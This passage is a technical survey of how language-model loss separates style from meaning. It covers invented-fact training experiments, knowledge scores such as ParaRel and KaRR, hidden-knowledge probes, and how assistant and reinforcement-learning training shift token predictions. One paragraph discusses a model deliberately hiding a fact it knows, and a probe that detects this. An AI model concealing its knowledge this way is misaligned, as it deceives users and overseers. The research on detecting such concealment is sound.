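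The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), but comparing the two families produced more groups of tokens than comparing model sizes or comparing base with post-trained models. Many of the groups consisted of tabs, spaces, quotation marks or pieces of web-page code. Two models with nearly equal loss can therefore differ considerably in how well they predict surface form.

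The method is probably better at finding such differences than at finding differences in knowledge. Tabs easily form a group because they appear in thousands of similar contexts. If one model knew a thousand more unrelated facts than another, the words that expressed those facts might have nothing else in common. The groups also overlap and leave out most of the text, so they cannot give each class's share of the loss. Repeating the training with a different random seed produces partly different groups.

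### Four hard cases

Hicke and Mimno's list of function words includes "not", although few words change the meaning of a sentence more. Sorting by word class therefore treats all loss on "not" alike, whether it is semantic or stylistic. Suppose a model is given "The drug is" and assigns probability 0.8 to "safe" and 0.2 to "not safe". If the next word is "not", the loss is 1.609 nats, all of it semantic. Now suppose all of the model's probability is on continuations that mean the drug is unsafe, with 0.2 on "not" and the rest on the contraction "isn't". The loss on "not" is again 1.609 nats, but all of it is stylistic.

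Sorting by recall doesn't help, because "is not" is too common in training data to count as a recalled pair, even when an earlier passage reported that the drug was dangerous. BehaviorBox found a group of negative contractions, such as "didn't" and "wouldn't", that the larger Llama 2 model predicted better. The description doesn't show whether that model better predicted the negation or the informal spelling.

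**Pronouns.** Suppose a novel reveals that the doctor is a woman, and 5,000 tokens later the nearby text leaves "he" and "she" equally likely. The full text can raise the probability of "she" from 0.5 to at most 1, a gain of 0.693 nats. LongPPL counts a token as key only if the gain exceeds 2 nats, so it excludes this pronoun even though only the distant text can settle the choice. The same is true of any token to which the nearby text gives a probability above 0.135. Fang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 1 nat, which would still exclude the pronoun.

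Li and Merrill wrote test passages for pronouns. Each passage introduced a man and a woman with different roles, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then referred to one of the roles. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" at that point, and the hybrid did better than the attention-only model. This tests whether a model has kept track of which person has which role, but it requires purpose-written text and does not divide the loss on ordinary documents.

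**Numbers.** Li and Merrill's broad classes group numerals with punctuation under "other", so a date or a dose counts as neither a content word nor a function word. LongPPL works well on the numbers in LongEval because nearby text gives almost no clue to them. But a number can also be part of a document's layout. BehaviorBox found one of the largest differences between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on VIII and XIII in chapter or section headings, Roman numerals a model can predict by counting.

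Synonyms cause problems for both ways of sorting tokens. If "big" and "large" would mean the same thing in a sentence and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss on either is 0.693 nats, all of it stylistic, but sorting by word class counts it as loss on a content word. If a novelist writes "commodious parlour" twice, sorting by use of context counts the second "parlour" as a recalled token, but the model has recalled the novelist's wording rather than a fact, since "sitting room" would have conveyed much the same thing.

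BehaviorBox found one clear case of two forms with the same meaning. Llama 2 was much better than OLMo 2 at predicting "morrow" in the old spelling "to-morrow", with a typical difference in probability of 0.76 between the 13-billion-parameter versions. Readers can easily tell from the description that this is a difference in spelling, but only because they already know that "to-morrow" and "tomorrow" are the same word.

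## Testing whether a fact survives rewording

After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" a high probability because it has learned something about France, or only because it has memorised the sentence. The loss on "Paris" can be the same in both cases, and sorting tokens would not reveal the difference, but rewording the sentence might. If the model has learned the fact, "Paris" should also be probable after "France is governed from" and as the answer to a question about France's capital.

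### Invented facts in pretraining

Well-known facts appear in training data in so many wordings that researchers can rarely tell which a model learned from. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions and training data, and inserted the passages into its training batches. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, once every 100 training steps. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the remaining forty appeared once.

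Each passage came with 15 probes, which are sentences that stop just before a short target phrase. There were five probes of each of these kinds:

| Probe | End of an example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "underwent significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Paraphrase | "experienced substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Combination of facts | "agreement with one of Mars' moons, namely" | "Deimos" |

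Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability of each target at every training step. It jumped soon after each exposure to a passage, then declined until the next one. The jump was largest for the original wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. Some of the drop in loss on a repeated passage is therefore specific to its wording. When the wording of the passages varied during training, the gap between the original wording and the paraphrases almost disappeared.

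Word-for-word repetition produced larger jumps on all three kinds of probe, but those gains also shrank faster. By step 2,000, both groups of passages showed about the same improvement.

The jump after an exposure was about the same size in versions of OLMo pretrained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but it was larger in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not because the model gets better at learning them.

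To measure forgetting, they computed what share of the total gain remained at each later step. This share fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

share lost between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ = *a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

With *a* = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The table gives *a* for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens and how much further training it takes for the fitted line to reach zero.

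| Probe | *a*, repeated passages | Gain gone after | *a*, paraphrased passages | Gain gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 95 billion tokens | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens |
| Combination of facts | 0.20 | 209 billion tokens | 0.15 | 759 billion tokens |

The points of total loss are extrapolated far beyond the experiment, which covered only about 6 billion tokens after the injections ended. Chang and colleagues conclude that varied wording slows forgetting, but the evidence for this on the paraphrase probes is weak. The difference in *a* is only 0.02 here and zero in the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

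They also propose that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, unless the fact recurs before the gain from seeing it fades. This would explain why models are bad at obscure facts. But *LMEnt* (2025), which traced facts through pretraining, found that models forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

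A model that has already learned that Mars has two moons could give "Deimos" a probability of about 0.5 before seeing the passage, which would limit its gain to 0.693 nats. Some small gains on combinations may be due to this limit. The paraphrase probes reword the text before the target but not the target itself, so a model could do well on them just by associating "Zorgon" with "Mars". Chang and colleagues also did not check whether the model could state any of these facts when asked.

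### Memorised facts that a model cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, checked this using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies from scratch, finetuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

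When each person had a single biography, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99 percent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times still failed. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6 percent.

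To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences about the person's birthday and education, not to the person. With five shuffled biographies, the classifiers predicted all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the biography.

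The low loss was real, but it depended on the whole preceding biography, and a question supplies only the name. The results for birth dates fit this explanation. The birth date always came directly after the name, and the model trained on single biographies answered 33 percent of questions about it correctly, far more than for the other facts.

Even without varied wording, when each person had only one biography, mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent. But in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models could almost never identify a person from the person's attributes, even if they had stored those attributes perfectly.

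Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to ask whether loss can measure knowledge in a carefully designed test. For each person, they kept some sentence templates out of training, so the test biographies described familiar people in unfamiliar wording. They measured the loss only on the tokens that state a fact, such as the person's birthplace.

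They compared this loss with that of an ideal predictor given only the frequency of each birthplace. That predictor's average loss is the entropy of the birthplace distribution, which would be log 200, or 5.30 nats, if 200 cities were equally common. A model's average loss can be lower than this entropy only if the model has learned something about particular people.

The loss dropped quickly to the level of the ideal predictor, stayed there for a while, and then fell again as the model learned about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a name to the person's attributes. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

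The loss on factual tokens can therefore fall without the model learning facts about individuals, and it can stay constant while training prepares the model to learn them. As soon as the model learned about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues could separate these stages because they had generated the biographies and could calculate the baseline, which is the loss of a predictor with general statistics but no specific facts. For ordinary text, this baseline is unknown.

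### Co-occurrence and factual association

A model can answer a direct question correctly and still be unable to use the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. They finetuned existing models on one of two kinds of text. The first stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The second gave the facts indirectly. A passage might state that Copperton is green and two other cities are red and blue, and then that the capital of Andoria is green. "Andoria" appears with all three cities, so the model has to connect the statements to predict the text well.

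Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with the probability of another city in the same place, and with the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Suppose these three probabilities are 0.9, 0.005 and 0.85. The loss on the true statement is only 0.105 nats, and the right city is 180 times as probable as the wrong one. But adding "not" barely lowers the probability of "Copperton", so the model has mostly learned that the two names occur together.

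The models trained on plain statements behaved in this way, but those trained on indirect references distinguished the true statement from its negation. This matters for Zhang and Wu's study of rewritten abstracts, which compared true versions with counterfactual ones, because a model could pass that comparison through co-occurrence alone.

The difference also appeared in the answers of LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters:

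| Training text | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect references | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

An example of a two-step question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?" The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

The loss could not have shown this weakness, because training on the plain statements had already lowered it to the entropy of the text, the lowest value possible. Zhang and colleagues then reset the upper two thirds of the model's layers, which they had found mostly stored co-occurrence, to their original values and trained the model again on the same text. The loss returned to its minimum, but accuracy rose to 71.3 percent on multiple choice and 51.2 percent on two-step questions. The two models had the same minimal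 loss on the same sentences but differed by more than 12 percentage points in how accurately they used the facts.

Five biographies per person were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, but ten wordings per fact were not enough for Zhang and colleagues. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the tests, since Allen-Zhu and Li asked direct questions, which Zhang and colleagues' models also answered perfectly. Varied wording seems to help a model recall a fact without necessarily helping it reason with that fact. The problem was also milder with real facts. On recent additions to Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.3 percent on multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 74.6 percent after training on indirect ones.

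### Scores that pool the wordings of a fact

Researchers can test existing models by asking for the same fact in several ways and combining the results. For this purpose, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. For example, "*X* originally aired on *Y*" and "*X* premiered on *Y*" express the same relation. They filled in *X* and had models choose *Y* from a list of suitable answers.

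Their consistency score is the share of pairs of patterns that produce the same answer, right or wrong. If seven of eight patterns give NBC and one gives ABC, 21 of the 28 pairs agree, for a score of 75 percent. A model that gave the most common answer for every *X* would score 100 percent, so Elazar and colleagues also counted the facts that a model got right with every pattern.

BERT-large, an older model that fills in blanks, had a consistency of 61.1 percent. It gave the right answer for 48.1 percent of facts with a standard pattern, 65.7 percent with at least one pattern, and 29.5 percent with every pattern. The share of facts counted as known therefore more than doubles if the model has to be right with only one pattern instead of all of them.

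Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use probabilities instead of counting successes. They describe a fact by a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, such as Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. Their score, KaRR, is

KaRR = √( p(*o* | *s*, *r*) / p(*o* | *s*) × p(*o* | *s*, *r*) / p(*o* | *r*) )

The first ratio measures how much more probable the object becomes when the prompt about Shakespeare also specifies the relation. The second measures how much more probable it becomes when a prompt about occupations also specifies Shakespeare. Each probability is summed over the different names for the object and averaged over different wordings of the prompt, with more weight given to wordings that are more probable under the model.

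For example, suppose a model assigns "playwright" a probability of 0.25 and "dramatist" 0.08 after "William Shakespeare worked as a", for a total of 0.33. After "The job of Swan of Avon is", which uses his nickname, the total is only 0.03. If the model assigns the first prompt nine times the probability of the second, p(*o* | *s*, *r*) is 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.30. Suppose also that the probability of these two words is 0.01 for Shakespeare with other relations and 0.003 for the occupations of other people. The ratios are then 30 and 100, and KaRR is about 55. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score exceeds 22, so this one passes despite the failure with the nickname, whereas a rule that required success with every wording would reject it.

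The logarithm of KaRR, here 4.0 nats, measures how much lower the semantic loss on the object is when the model has both the subject and the relation than, on average, when it has only one. Like Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing answers, KaRR is a ratio, so it can be high when the probability itself is low. If an object's probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.005, KaRR is 25 and the fact counts as known, although the model would give that answer only once in 200 attempts. Conversely, a true answer that is common for its relation can fail the test even when its probability is high. If p(*o* | *r*) is 0.25, the second ratio cannot exceed 4, so the first must be above 121 for the fact to pass.

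Dong and colleagues compared KaRR with human ratings of what GPT2-XL knew about 410 facts. The rank correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for a score based on ParaRel. They also made false facts from answers the model often gives regardless of the subject. KaRR counted 1.9 percent of these as known, while checking whether the answer was among the model's ten most likely outputs counted 64 percent. But they chose the threshold of 22 to match human ratings of this older model, so it may not suit other models.

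### Knowledge that a model seldom states

All these scores would count a fact as unknown if the model gave the answer a very low probability in every wording. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can know such facts. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines a model's knowledge, *K*, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. It then averages *K* over paraphrases of the question. Knowledge is perfect if *K* is 1.

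*K* depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can also use the model's intermediate calculations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's internal state to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and tested it on questions not used in training. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than any external one.

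They illustrate this by asking the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
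| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3 of 8 pairs | 5 of 8 pairs | 8 of 8 pairs |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, although the correct answers have a total probability of about 0.012. That probability makes the semantic component of the loss about 4.4 nats, which on its own would suggest that the model has not learned the manufacturer.

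Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. *K* was higher with the internal score than with the best external score for every model and every type of question. The difference averaged 40 percent, and was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

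"Perfect knowledge" overstates some of these cases. In the Volvo example, the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" is below 0.5, so as a classifier it would reject every answer, including the right ones. *K* also depends on which wrong answers are included in the comparison. To save computation, the experiment used only one wording of each question, so it does not show that hidden knowledge survives rewording.

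It also doesn't show that no output could reveal this knowledge. The definition requires a comparison with all possible external scores, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. Asking the model to judge an answer always worked better than using the probability of producing it, which is why Llama's gap was so small. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that apparently hidden facts may be ones a model can recall only in the right context. It tested 2,150 facts with ten questions each and found that models that had stored nearly all the facts still could not recall 25 to 33 percent of facts without reasoning first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by supplying the first token of the answer and checking whether the model can complete it. To rule out guessing, it compares the results with those from equally plausible wrong first tokens. Whether models have hidden knowledge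 is still disputed, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

### Whether output probability can count as knowledge

There is a good case for defining a model's knowledge by its output probabilities. They determine what text the model produces, and information that never affects an output cannot help or harm anyone. A probe of the model's internals can also detect information that the model does not use. If a fact appears only when the prompt changes, a broader set of prompts will reveal it without access to those internals.

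The argument against relying on output probability is that it can overstate or understate what a model knows. Zhang and colleagues' models had the lowest possible loss on facts they could hardly use, while Gemma had a high loss on the maker of the Volvo B58 even though there was some sign of the right answer inside the model. Facts can also interfere with one another. When models in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* failed every question about a fact they had learned from repeated statements, 225 of their 327 wrong answers contained material from facts learned later.

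Most of this evidence counts against relying on a single probability, not against using output probabilities at all. The negation test, ParaRel, KaRR and the request to judge an answer all use outputs, and together they can reveal much of what the loss on one sentence misses. It seems reasonable to say that a model knows a fact if the right answer stays probable, or at least more probable than the alternatives, across many wordings and uses. On this view, knowledge is a matter of degree, and the result depends on which wordings and uses the tester includes.

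This approach fails if a model deliberately hides a fact it has learned, because it could answer every version of the question misleadingly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a model with several possible answers and uses its internal state to find the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified known answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. The signal stayed strong when a model hid its answer, and fell to the level of an unknown fact when researchers had removed the fact from the model. But the method needs a list of candidate answers, so it can only check for knowledge that an overseer has thought to ask about.

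## Comparing a model before and after further training

A base model that could answer a question may instead continue the text, for example with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. To see what changed, researchers can run both versions over the same text, usually a response the post-trained model generated, and compare their predictions at every token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the response so far, and the researchers record its prediction for the next token.

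One way to compare the predictions is by rank: was the token the post-trained model chose also the base model's first choice, its second, or its hundredth? Another is the KL divergence, with the post-trained model in the place of the true text. If the post-trained model gives the next token *w* a probability of p(*w*) and the base model gives it q(*w*), then

KL divergence = Σ p(*w*) log [p(*w*) / q(*w*)]

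Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and both models can begin their answers in only three ways:

| First word | Base model | Post-trained model | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.161 |
| "The" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.555 |
| "It's" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.394 |

On the first word of the post-trained model's answers, the base model's average loss is 0.394 nats higher than the post-trained model's own. If every answer goes on to name Paris, all of this is a difference in wording. More generally, the divergence between two models' answers splits in the same way as the loss:

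divergence over texts = divergence over meanings + average divergence over wordings of the same meaning

The stylistic and semantic terms are hard to compute because they require the same sum over wordings that makes the loss hard to split. Researchers have instead looked at which tokens change after further training.

### Assistant training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. The chat model responded to 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token, and the researchers looked up each token's rank in the base model's predictions.

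| Type of position | Rank in the base model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or worse | 7.8% |

The shifted share was similarly low, at roughly 5 to 7 percent, between Llama 2 and Vicuna and between Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. Most shifted tokens were classed as stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In one answer, the unshifted words included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The differences were largest at the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

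Lin and colleagues conclude that this training mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had suggested the same idea earlier that year, calling it the superficial alignment hypothesis, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to train a good assistant. Lin and colleagues also tested the idea without further training, by prompting base models with general instructions and three examples in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, the prompted base models matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

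The prompting result is good evidence that the base models already had most of the knowledge. The token counts are weaker evidence that only style changed, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's earlier words. Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and the chat model begins with "Sorry" where the base model would have begun with "First". Once "Sorry" is in the text, the base model can complete the refusal by itself, so perhaps one token in fifty is shifted even though the two responses have opposite meanings. Several of the commonly shifted tokens, including "cannot" and "sorry", begin refusals.

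A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes. If post-training raises the probability of a model's top-ranked token from 0.4 to 0.99, the position counts as unshifted, although the loss on that token falls by 0.906 nats.

### How much of the change is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part by its effect on test scores. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for each token. They trained only this layer of the base model to imitate the chat model's predictions. They call whatever the base model gained this way superficial knowledge, because the layers that combine information from different tokens had not changed.

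| Llama 2 model | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
| 7B base with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0 |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 |
| 13B base with new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0 |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0 |

They calculated that the new layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness, and 58 percent of the improvement in mathematics.

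One of their examples asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model added three prices without multiplying by the quantities and got $203. With the new last layer, it began with "To find the total cost" instead of a heading, worked through the quantities, and reached $204 + $160 + $330, but gave the sum as $894. The chat model correctly wrote $694. Chen and colleagues treat the new opening as style and the corrected digit as deeper knowledge. But the opening also seems to have helped the model set up the problem properly, so a change that is "superficial" in their sense can still affect the answer.

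In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how much information it takes to adapt a model. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can learn. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they searched for short programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on it.

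A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from below 30 percent to 72.2 percent. The length of these programs depends partly on prediction loss, because the model itself compresses the prompts and examples they store.

But the pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4 percent. The post-trained version scored up to 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach them. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

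These results support the hypothesis in the sense that adapting a model can take very little new information. They do not show that the information is about style, because a 545-byte prompt can describe a method for solving problems as well as a format.

### Reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the tokens in correct solutions more probable and those in wrong solutions less probable. By Lin and colleagues' measure, this changes even fewer tokens than training on example solutions does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that 95.1 percent of positions were unshifted and 0.2 percent were shifted after reinforcement learning, compared with 78.9 percent and 5.5 percent after training on example solutions.

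Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked which tokens this training needs. They sorted tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. Qwen3-8B wrote more than a million tokens of solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20 percent. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks because they seem to determine which way a solution goes.

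They then updated the model using only the forks, the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows accuracy first for training on all tokens, then for training on forks only, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% |
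| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% |

Training on only the forks, a fifth of the tokens, did no harm on average and helped the larger models considerably. Training on only the other 80 percent worked much worse. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on forks also wrote solutions 24 percent longer on average, which may account for some of its advantage. Training on forks also did better with Llama 3.1 8B, but both scores were so low that Wang, Yu and colleagues consider the result less convincing.

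This experiment shows which tokens provide a useful training signal, but not where the trained model's behaviour differs from the original's, because every update changes weights that the model uses at all positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested where behaviour differs by swapping tokens between models. The researchers let the base version of Qwen2.5-32B write solutions, but took the next token from a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly.

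Replacing an average of 38 of the base model's tokens per solution, about 4 percent, with the trained model's choices raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 percent to 25 percent, matching the trained model. Substituting 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions was enough to lower its accuracy back to 8 percent. Matching a model trained with a more effective method took more replacements, about 280 per solution, and raised accuracy from 8 to 44 percent. Even where the base and trained models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time.

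The more effective method also changed predictions the base model had been confident about, so the tokens that differed were not always forks in Wang, Yu and colleagues' sense. Selecting tokens by entropy would therefore miss some of the important ones.

### Disputes about high-entropy tokens

Later work confirms the result for mathematics but not for every kind of reasoning. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage of forks on AIME 2024. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL on visual problems. Its average score was 57.1 when trained on all tokens and 56.5 when trained on only the 20 percent with the highest entropy. Tokens that depend on the image often have low entropy because the image makes the model confident. Selecting by entropy therefore missed about 40 percent of the tokens most sensitive to the image.

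High entropy can also come from wording alone. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model being uncertain between "company" and "company's", a choice with no real effect on the solution. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled the tokens that set out a strategy. Most of these had high entropy, but they made up less than 10 percent of all high-entropy tokens. Many of the other high-entropy tokens reflected variation in phrasing or calculation. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a model's overall token entropy does not reliably indicate how well it reasons, and failed solutions have higher entropy than successful ones.

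The split of a single token's loss explains why entropy cannot separate the two cases. Averaged over the tokens that could come next, the split becomes

entropy of the next token = information it gives about the final answer + entropy that remains once the answer is known

The entropy of the next word doesn't show whether the choice is a fork, meaning one that changes the chance of a right answer. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "So" or "Thus", and the solution has a 50 percent chance of being right after either. The entropy is 0.693 nats, and none of it is information about whether the answer will be right. Now suppose the next word is equally likely to be "So" or "Wait", and the chance of a right answer is 20 percent after "So" and 80 percent after "Wait". This choice is a fork. The entropy is still 0.693 nats, but 0.193 nats of it is now information about whether the answer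 will be right.

Measuring the first term requires examining the text that follows a token. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does something close to this by substituting different tokens at the same position and having the model continue from each. This takes far more computation than computing an entropy, because the model has to generate a separate set of continuations for each candidate token.

### "However", "Okay" and "Wait"

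Lin and colleagues count "however" among their stylistic tokens, and Wang, Yu and colleagues count it among their forks. Although its word class doesn't change, it may introduce a routine disclaimer in a chat model's reply, while in a proof it may introduce the objection that makes the model abandon its approach.

An opening word that looks purely stylistic can change how accurately a model solves problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model begin its solutions with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 78 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. For Qwen3-14B, beginning with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent. Longer solutions do not fully explain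 the gain, since some other openings made Olmo's responses twice as long but less accurate than with no fixed opening.

Reinforcement learning itself raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65, which lowered the loss on the opening from 1.97 to 0.43 nats. The trained and base models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens. Averaged over a typical response of 6,700 tokens, this drop in loss is about 0.0002 nats per token, even though the opening can account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

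The loss on the opening also has a semantic part, even though the phrase seems empty. Suppose the base model's chance of answering a problem correctly rises from 42 percent to 78 percent after the opening. If the solution turns out to be right, the semantic part is log 0.78 − log 0.42, or 0.62 nats, which is nearly a third of the loss. The remaining 1.35 nats are stylistic.

"Okay" has this effect because it opened 83 percent of the artificial reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay", starting with "Chicken" gave 37.2 percent accuracy, up from 2.4 percent. When they also used "Okay" to label questions, starting with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

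The evidence on "wait" is more complicated. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs starting from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens in 17 of the runs, so models can evidently learn to solve these problems without it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words in models that did use them, and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance.

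But when a model does write "wait", the word can indicate an earlier error. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1 percent of the beginnings with errors and 19.9 percent of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The word became a somewhat better sign of an error, though it also appeared more often when there was none.

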